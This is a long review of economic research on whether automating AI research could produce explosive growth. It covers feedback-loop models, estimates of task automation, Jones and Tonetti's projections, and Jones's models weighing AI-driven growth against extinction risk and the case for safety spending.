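AI might also do research in fields other than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Korinek and Basil Halperin, both economists at the University of Virginia, wrote the paper with Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who had published an earlier model of a software explosion through Forethought, a research non-profit.

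Two feedback loops can overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research speeds up progress in others. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which can run more AI systems that do research. In the economic loop, research raises output, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

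*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for whether growth accelerates. The test uses a matrix showing, for each pair of fields, the percentage by which the yearly gain in one rises when the level of the other rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, roughly how much the network as a whole amplifies gains, exceeds one.

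An invented example shows why the links between fields matter. Suppose 1% better software raises the yearly gain in software by 0.7% and the yearly gain in hardware by 0.4%, while 1% better hardware raises them by 0.5% and 0.6%. Neither field could accelerate alone, because both 0.7 and 0.6 are below one. But if software improves by 1% and hardware by 0.8%, the yearly gain in software rises by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%, and the yearly gain in hardware rises by 0.4% + 0.48% = 0.88%. Each yearly gain rises by 1.1 times as much as the technology itself, so growth speeds up in both fields. This factor of 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue.

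Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, in which machines take over all software research and 5% of the research in other fields. The model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Restrepo had made a similar observation about the 2017 model. But the simulation assumes that AI can do all software research, which is the hardest part of the scenario to establish.

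### Data as the source of feedback

Feedback can also arise without researchers. AI systems need data about the work they are supposed to do, and in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), MIT economists Farboodi, Koh and Xia model people and machines as producing that data as a by-product of working. More data makes machines more productive at a task, and eventually cheaper than the people whose work helped train them.

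If the stock of machines is fixed, this process is slow and growth eventually stops. The fraction of tasks left to people falls as a power of time, so if it took one year to halve that fraction, it might take four years to halve it again and sixteen to halve it a third time.

If people can save and build more machines, however, Farboodi and colleagues prove that output becomes infinite in finite time, even if additional data brings steeply diminishing returns. Suppose people save 20% of output, each $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 5% a year. If better data doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows by 15% a year. The extra machines increase production, which generates more data and speeds up growth again.

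The proof does not require an elasticity of substitution between tasks above one, whereas Nordhaus needed an elasticity above one between capital and labour for his accelerating growth. In this model, machines eventually become good enough to replace people at every task, so the tasks left to people stop limiting growth. Wages stagnate in the long run. However, the model assumes that all producers share their data freely. Real companies guard their data, which would weaken the loop.

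### Feedback takes time

In the equations above, each improvement feeds back immediately, but a real AI system must be designed, trained and tested before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time and argues that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

Suppose an AI system with ability A can build a successor with ability A + A × A. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, in the fifth generation, more than three million. If each generation takes six months, the fifth arrives after two and a half years. If ability instead grows continuously, at a rate of A × A per six months, it reaches infinity after the first six months. When each generation takes a fixed amount of time, ability stays finite at every date, however large the gain per generation, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period.

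A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink quickly. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI systems design faster chips and then run on them, each doubling of speed might take half as long as the one before, so if the first doubling took two years, a singularity would come after four. When generation times shrink fast enough, each improvement can be small, as long as the improvements add up without limit.

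Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. An AI system can revise the tools around it in seconds, but better ways of training a large model take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He thinks it quite plausible that growth will accelerate while machines take over from people, settle at a fast exponential rate set by the machines' own speed, and finally level off.

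This is a strong objection to a literal singularity, including the one in the six-year simulation. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that progress would be fast, since ability in the example still rises three-million-fold in two and a half years. Ord notes that AI could be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve. If it made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

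He also warns that if some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many economists' models would imply a singularity, even though the pattern is consistent with growth that stays finite forever. If returns fall below the threshold now, faster growth later could still make up for it.

### Research tasks that still need people

At the 2025 meeting on transformative AI, Benjamin Jones objected that the parts of research that AI cannot speed up would limit progress. Using a related model, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti stress how long such tasks could hold back growth.

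Tadepalli's model gives this objection a number. If AI can do a fraction m of research tasks, unlimited computing power can raise total research to at most

human research ÷ (1 − m)^2.6

The exponent of 2.6 comes from an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the maximum is about six times what people could do alone, and if it can do 90%, the maximum is about 370 times. To sustain an explosion, AI has to take over tasks quickly enough to keep raising this maximum and become efficient enough to supply the labour needed to reach it. Progress on one cannot make up for a lack of progress on the other.

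To estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how METR's 96 timed tasks vary in length, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that it could not do before. Of every 100 hours of work that still need people, 40 remain after one doubling and 16 after two. Tadepalli attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power, and counts only the software part.

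An explosion requires two returns to exceed one. The return for AI's ability to take on new tasks is 3.45, so human bottlenecks look unlikely to prevent an explosion. The return for efficiency is only 1.07. In simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, both returns exceed one 49% of the time. Tadepalli does not regard this as the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects how widely the published estimates disagree. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for more of the spread in the results than all the other inputs combined.

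This reply answers Jones only if a task's length is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. The estimate uses length as the only measure of difficulty, and people can finish METR's tasks in a sitting or a few days. Choosing which question deserves a year's work may be hard for reasons other than length.

### Limits of computing power and experiments

AI researchers also have to run experiments, which need chips. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training runs. If the number of AI researchers rises tenfold while the number of chips available for experiments stays the same, each researcher has a tenth as many chips.

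How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make up for fewer experiments. One attempt to measure this used changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues report that it was inconclusive.

A second limit is that better algorithms may be of little use in training without more chips, because much of the past progress in algorithms has mainly benefited very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which a model's capability equals its training computing power multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but algorithm quality above the level of computing power adds nothing. With 10 units of computing power, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect.

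However, researchers may have developed algorithms for large models because they expected to have more chips each year. If chips became scarce, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with few. The supply of chips can also grow. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and in Davidson and colleagues' economic loop, faster economic growth pays for more computing power. But new chip factories and power stations take years to build, and in the United States local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

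Tadepalli's simulation leaves out shortages of computing power for both experiments and training. Including them would lower the probability of an explosion below 49%.

### The feedback loop in late 2026

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it is now. Most of them are university economists, and METR, where Cunningham works, supported the project. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Since both research effort and software efficiency have been tripling each year, they assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if 4.5 extra points double the productivity of AI research, or raise it by about 15% per point.

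The actual gain seems to be about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up the company's engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in spring 2026 the engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold.

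Their threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and the tripling comes from a 2024 study. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 9% per point, which is about what Cunningham and colleagues measured. Ho's estimate would also raise Tadepalli's score for efficiency from 1.07 to about 2.1, although Tadepalli is interested in the cost of running models, and estimates like Ho's mostly concern training. Other estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The evidence is too uncertain to say with confidence which side of the threshold AI research is on.

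AI's role in this loop is also growing. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how far Claude led each kind of work. Tadepalli notes that the company sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time, but published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check individual ratings.

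A share of 26% is far from the complete automation of software research that Davidson and colleagues simulate. If AI could do only those tasks, research could increase at most about 2.2-fold under Tadepalli's formula, however many chips Anthropic had. But Claude also helps with work that it does not lead, and the share rose by at least 25 percentage points in six months. The survey behind the 9% estimate came before much of that rise, so the estimate may already be too low.

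Even an explosion in AI research might take a long time to affect the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones needed in other industries. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a manager made a good decision, so AI could improve much faster at the narrow skills than at the broad ones.

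The economic loop has so far been weak outside the AI industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. For now, AI companies pay for most of their research with investors' money, in the expectation that the rest of the economy will eventually buy what they make.

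## Jones and Tonetti on the tasks that hold growth back

The models of explosive growth start from machines that can do research, or soon will. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti instead measure what automation did for American growth over 70 years, then use the result to project what AI might do. They conclude that growth could explode, but slowly. Their numbers have changed between drafts. Unless a later source is named, those below come from the 29 March draft, which they call preliminary.

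### Essential tasks and two ways to do each

As in the 2017 model that Jones built with Aghion and Benjamin Jones, output requires a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential. The new model adds more detail about who does them:

output of a task = machine productivity × machines + human productivity × people

Tasks substitute poorly for one another, but within each task machines can replace people completely.

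Firms assign each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk costs $40 an hour and checks 20 invoices in that time, so each invoice costs $2 to check. A machine that costs $10 an hour and checks four is more expensive, at $2.50 each. Once it can check five, the costs are equal, and any further improvement leads the firm to switch.

The firm gains from the switch only later, because both methods cost the same when it switches. In ten years the clerk will still check about 20 invoices an hour, while the machine may check twice as many as before. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat automation as moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

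### What unlimited software would be worth

Suppose AI made software free and unlimited. Call the output of software S and the output of everything else R. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, total output Y is given by

1 ÷ Y = a ÷ S + b ÷ R

where a and b are constants. Because software in a competitive market earns what its last unit adds to output, its share of GDP is the same as the share of a ÷ S in the total on the right. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so a ÷ S makes up 2% of 1 ÷ Y and b ÷ R makes up 98%.

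If S now grows without limit, a ÷ S shrinks to zero and b ÷ R stays as it was:

1 ÷ new Y = 0.98 ÷ Y

New output is Y ÷ 0.98, a gain of about 2%. For any share of GDP s and any elasticity σ below one, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Share of GDP that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
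| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The third row corresponds to AI doing all the work that someone could do remotely at a computer. Jones and Tonetti put this work at half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP, or a third of GDP. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in that third makes the country only about a fifth richer.

The formula assumes that nothing else changes, so workers whose tasks become free do not move to other tasks. This assumption matters a good deal. If all the freed workers and equipment were equally good at the remaining tasks, unlimited software would add 4% to output at an elasticity of 0.5, and unlimited output of tasks worth a third of GDP would add 78% at an elasticity of 0.3. The 2017 paper let workers move, so it found that making half of all tasks free would raise output fourfold, rather than double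 it as in the table.

Computers provide some evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to the owners of computing equipment fell from about 4.3% in the dot-com boom to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew. Any elasticity below one would produce that pattern, so it is not evidence for 0.3 in particular. Jones and Tonetti base that figure on published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, and the estimates they cite range from 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating another task.

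Workers who do the remaining tasks may benefit. In slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), Jones recalls Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating three quarters of a job can make the last quarter more valuable. Drivers don't benefit in this way if a machine can do their whole job.

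### Dating automation with ChatGPT

To measure automation's past contribution, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines had taken over each task, and no statistical agency records this. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead.

They first asked it to list 100 or more tasks that had been essential in an industry throughout the period and that people could in principle do. For car-making, their examples were assembling engines, attaching tyres and managing the factory. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year. In the computer industry it shrank by 4.2% a year between 1987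 and 2017.

The next step is to separate the growth due to better machines from the growth due to better workers. Labour productivity in private business, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. But automation concentrates the same workforce on fewer tasks, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at their tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, this effect is 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points a year. That leaves −0.1 points for workers' improvement at their tasks and all other sources of productivity growth combined.

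Machines have to explain the rest:

TFP growth = −0.1 + capital share × machines' lead over people

Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap was at least three points in all six sectors that Jones and Tonetti studied.

The official data count extra schooling separately, which makes it less odd that people hardly improved in 70 years. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than a graduate of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

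These figures are minimums if firms tend to automate the tasks where labour is most expensive. Jones and Tonetti think this is likely because of Moravec's paradox, Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. For example, chess was automated before folding laundry.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines had kept improving after 1950 but that firms could use them only for tasks already automated by that year. The output of those tasks would have become cheaper and taken a smaller share of spending. By 2023 capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, so better machines would have improved only a very small part of the economy. Capital's share actually rose to 42%.

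Jones and Tonetti estimate that TFP growth in private business would have been 87% lower if automation had been frozen. In the industries where they froze automation in 1987, the reduction in TFP growth ranges from 20% for computers to 57% for motor vehicles.

How much growth comes from automation depends on what one counts. Automation contributes nothing if one counts only the moment a task switches to machines, and nearly everything if one also counts all the later improvement in those machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's share of growth at around half.

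The result is also sensitive to ChatGPT's dates. If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the evidence that machines drove growth nearly disappears. The elasticity matters less. At 0.1 the loss from freezing automation is 57%, and at 0.5 it is 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti intend to repeat the queries many times to calculate margins of error. The 87% figure is provisional until they do so or someone checks the dates by hand.

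### Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or infinite income by 2060

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their forecasts. The economy pays for research out of its output, and new ideas improve machines a great deal but people by only an assumed 0.5% a year. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Ideas get harder to find at the rate Jones had estimated for the whole economy (β = 3).

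The first forecast assumes that AI continues the historical pattern in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been if growth had stayed at 2%.

In the second scenario, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. This is an economic singularity in the strict sense, and it happens only if machines eventually take over every essential task.

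The simulation starts in 2020, when growth in the second forecast is already 4.2%. American output per hour has since grown at about half that rate, so the 40 years in the result are better counted from whenever machines throughout the economy begin to improve like computers.

Jones and Tonetti also model three long-run paths for automation: machines take over every task, leave 3% of tasks to people forever, or keep reducing the human share without ever reaching zero. If 3% stays human, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If historical trends continue, however, growth looks the same on all three paths for the next 75 years, so people alive today could not use growth statistics to tell which path they were on.

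In the version of the first forecast where the human share keeps shrinking, a 1% larger economy eventually pays for enough new ideas to make people 0.95% richer. With the population growing by 1% a year, this feedback gives long-run growth of 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 19% a year. The forecast looks calm because the economy takes so long to approach this rate that it hardly affects this century. The rate is also very sensitive to the strength of the feedback, since 0.90 would give 9% and anything above one would produce an explosion.

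Forecast growth is somewhat faster in later versions. In the May slides, growth in the second forecast reaches 13% by 2040, and income in 2050 is 23.5 times what it would have been on the old trend, up from 7.4 times in the March draft. The historical estimate of machines' lead over people also changed, from five percentage points a year or more in an abstract posted on Marginal Revolution in February to at least three in the March draft.

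The published essay based on this work is more cautious about the near term. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reports that replacing all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The formula above gives 35% at an elasticity of 0.3 and 19% at 0.2, so Jones seems to have lowered the elasticity. The post adds that better health might matter more to people than the extra output.

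### The critics on speed, tasks and old data

Most critics accept the history but object to using it as a guide to AI. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak at the forecasting conference Manifest, predicts in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that can learn many kinds of task had much effect on the economy. Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity would stop mattering once people were no longer the weak links, so the main disagreement is over when general-purpose robots will arrive. The blogger expects them around 2030, whereas the slow forecast implies the 2040s or later.

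Most of the post's argument depends on that date, and the evidence for the date is weak. The post infers progress in physical work largely from tests of mental work, and assumes that the remaining problems with robots are ordinary engineering. If robots arrived 20 years later, much of the post's disagreement with Jones and Tonetti would disappear.

A second objection concerns the fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include running a kindergarten, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. In their model, even a small task eventually limits all output if it stays human forever. Bayesian Investor replies that an economy can grow very fast without automated football. This seems right for at least some of the tasks, since building more factories requires electricians but not footballers. Jones and Tonetti tried a version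 in which people invent new goods that require new tasks, but left it for later research because it made the model much more complicated.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model contains little about AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every task at once, whereas companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, since those are the most valuable to automate. The model also leaves out "digital workers", whose numbers would grow through investment in AI and who would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth. Coey concedes that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model with them.

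The elasticity is based on decades when machines could do only narrow jobs. Other economists' models of AI and growth use higher values. Tadepalli finds values between 0.5 and 0.67 in three of them and adopts 0.61. At that value, unlimited output of the tasks that make up a third of GDP would raise total GDP by 89%, compared with 19% at an elasticity of 0.3. Nobody has measured how easily an economy can work around a scarce task when millions of AI researchers are looking for a way to do so.

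### Why one explosion takes 40 years and another takes six

Davidson and colleagues also combine automated research with bottlenecks, yet their simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

| | Jones and Tonetti, fast forecast | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Automation at the start | About four fifths of all tasks, then roughly 4% of the rest each year | All software research and 5% of research in other fields |
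| What speeds up research | A richer economy | A richer economy, and progress in related fields |
| Kinds of ideas | One | A separate kind for each field |
| Time to a singularity | About 40 years | Less than six years |

The second row probably accounts for much of the difference. When research depends on the economy's output, doubling the economy at most doubles research spending, so the growth rate can roughly double too. If growth starts at 4.2% a year and rises in proportion to income, it takes about 24 years (1 ÷ 0.042) to become infinite, even if ideas never get harder to find. In Davidson and colleagues' model, better software can speed up research directly. Software efficiency has been roughly tripling every year, and a feedback loop that starts at that speed can finish long before national income doubles.

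Jones and Tonetti also use a single estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find for everything from chips to nursing. Under that estimate, doubling research effort eventually improves technology by only about a quarter. For software, several published estimates imply that the same increase in effort would more than double the level of technology. Davidson and colleagues model fields separately, so they can include a sector that can sustain its own acceleration, which an economy-wide average would hide.

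The two models differ less on bottlenecks than their dates suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines take over the last weak links, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough. They disagree about how fast automation can realistically be. Even the faster Stanford forecast begins with machines taking over about 4% of the remaining tasks a year, while Tadepalli's estimate from METR's tests implies that AI learns to do more than 90% of the remaining work each year.

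METR measures how fast AI's abilities are growing, mostly in software, while Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast firms across the economy have actually handed tasks to machines. Jones illustrates the gap between ability and use with self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless cars completed a 2005 desert race organized by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The gap may be much shorter in software research, because the companies that build AI also use it. A six-year explosion is therefore more plausible in AI research than in GDP.

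### Slow benefits and fast harms

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make some of the dangers arrive sooner. Large gains require machines to strengthen almost every link, while a person who wants to cause harm needs to break only one. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

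In the production function, a shortage of one task can lower GDP far more than an abundance of it can raise GDP. If a task is worth 2% of GDP and the elasticity of substitution is one half, unlimited output of the task adds only 2% to GDP. Cutting its output to a tenth raises its term in the equation tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20. The total becomes 0.98 + 0.20 = 1.18, and GDP, which is the reciprocal of that total, falls by 15%. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the same cut would halve GDP, while unlimited output would add less than 1%.

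Real losses would depend on how long the damage lasted and whether people found a substitute. Attackers also have weak links. Someone releasing a virus must obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid the police, and an AI that only writes code cannot do all of that. The argument is strongest for cyberattacks because they involve fewer physical steps. Jones thinks the main economic changes may take 30 years, but he notes in the slides that the risks could arrive well before then. He proposes using the intervening time to prepare.

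## Charles Jones on weighing growth against the risk of extinction

Jones argues that AI's dangers may arrive before most of its benefits. If so, people need a way to judge how much danger the benefits are worth. He had already proposed one in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. He supposes that AI could raise growth to 10% a year but might also kill everyone, and works out how long people should keep using it.

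### Putting a price on survival

Economists infer the value of survival from what people give up to avoid small risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 less pay for a job that lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they give up $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American government agencies use figures of about that size to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

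Jones spreads the $10 million over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, which gives $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

The method comes from health economics, and Jones helped develop it. He and Robert Hall used it in 2007 to explain why richer countries spend more of their income on health. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he argued that a society may want slower growth as it gets richer if new technologies cause deaths.

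### When to switch AI off

In Jones's simple model, society chooses the number of years, T, for which it runs AI. Consumption grows at rate g during that time, with a yearly chance δ of extinction. People then switch AI off and live on whatever level of consumption they have reached. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk come at once. The best T gives the highest value of

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

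The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is utility, which measures how good life is at consumption c, with today's consumption set to 1.

One more year of AI costs δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times everything people would lose. It brings g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption times the value of one more unit of it. Society should stop when the two are equal, which means when

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

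The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population and the discount rate cancel because they multiply both the cost and the benefit.

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, growth divided by risk is 10. A year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption today, so another year of AI raises consumption by 10% and brings an expected loss worth 6% (1% × 6). As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life becomes more valuable, and they stop using AI when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is only 5, which is below 6, so they should never start.

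How long they continue depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| Risk aversion | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

With log utility, a year of life is worth 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's. This reaches 10 when log c is 4, which means consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving 40 years of 1% annual risk is 67%. With risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

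In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones says that the one-in-three gamble surprised him. He adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

### Why a ceiling on utility changes the answer

With risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Utility is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold, and it can never exceed 7. Extinction would therefore lose 6 units of utility, while higher consumption can add at most 1. Log utility has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in consumption can justify almost any risk.

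The difference is larger if AI raises growth to 30% a year, still with a 1% yearly risk. Under log utility, society should then run AI for 80 years, accepting a 55% chance of extinction in return for consumption about 26 billion times today's. With risk aversion of 2, it should stop after five years, when the total risk taken is about 5%.

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction is one-time rather than yearly. Society either adopts AI permanently and takes that risk, or never adopts it and keeps growing at 2% a year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, so he does not have to guess the actual risk.

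Jones also considers an immediate singularity that makes consumption infinite. With risk aversion of 2, utility would jump from 6 to its ceiling of 7, which would justify an extinction risk of up to one in seven, or 14%, if consumption would otherwise stand still. But ordinary growth would gradually bring people close to that ceiling, and at Jones's discount rate this halves the acceptable risk to 7%. With risk aversion of 3, it is 2.6%. Under log utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable, a result Jones finds unappealing.

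Economists commonly assume risk aversion above 1, but they measure it from ordinary choices, and nobody has observed how people value consumption at 50 times today's level. Trammell has questioned the fixed ceiling. A person with unlimited wealth 1,000 years ago could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone, so new products may raise the best life that money can buy.

The model also implies that richer people should accept less extinction risk from AI in exchange for growth. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most about 0.8%.

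### Why longer lives reverse it

An AI that can speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 4.9% to 29% if risk aversion is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if it is 3.

The ceiling on utility does not limit the value of extra years of life. In Jones's baseline, each year counts for 2% less than the year before, 1% for mortality and 1% for discounting, so a benefit that people enjoy every year is worth 50 times its yearly value (1 ÷ 0.02). If AI halves mortality, the rate falls to 1.5% and the same benefit is worth 67 times its yearly value. Accepting a risk of extinction in exchange for that gain is worthwhile as long as the risk is below 25% (1 − 50/67), even if AI adds nothing to consumption.

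In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if AI brings no medical gains, but raises it if AI does. With risk aversion of 2, discounting the future less reduces the acceptable risk for a singularity from 7.1% to 3.1% without medical gains. With medical gains, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because many future generations would also live longer. In this example, lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever. In another example, a fixed number of people are born each year, and doubling their lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

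These results depend heavily on how one values additional people. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a pseudonymous blog post (harsimony, 2024), starts from an acceptable risk of 30%. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk rises to 52% when every extra person counts equally, but falls to 8% under one rule that gives extra people rapidly diminishing weight.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people would think extinction worse. His comparison also assumes that mortality would stay at 1% forever without AI. If ordinary medical research would eventually lengthen lives too, AI would only bring those gains sooner, and the acceptable risk would be lower.

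### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and works out how much society should spend to make it safer. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it infected. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread across 20 years, that is over 5% of GDP a year.

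Spending may not remove the risk, however. In Jones's baseline, the chance of extinction in about ten years' time is 1%, and safety work can eliminate at most half of it:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^x

where x is total spending, measured in years of GDP. He places no value on future generations in this baseline.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
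| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model with 10 million random combinations of assumptions, including risks between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was low or the spending ineffective.

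These shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that eliminating all the removable risk in the baseline would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. The equation seems to include the cost of one year's spending but the benefit of ten years'.

If the sacrifice counts in all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of survival, so the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's spending figure of 15.8% then applies to a 10% risk, and his figure of 8.3% applies to a 5% risk. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so someone who trusts those estimates can still justify enormous spending. At a 1% risk, spending is worthwhile only if safety work is much more effective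 than he assumes in the baseline. The abstract of the book chapter based on the paper repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

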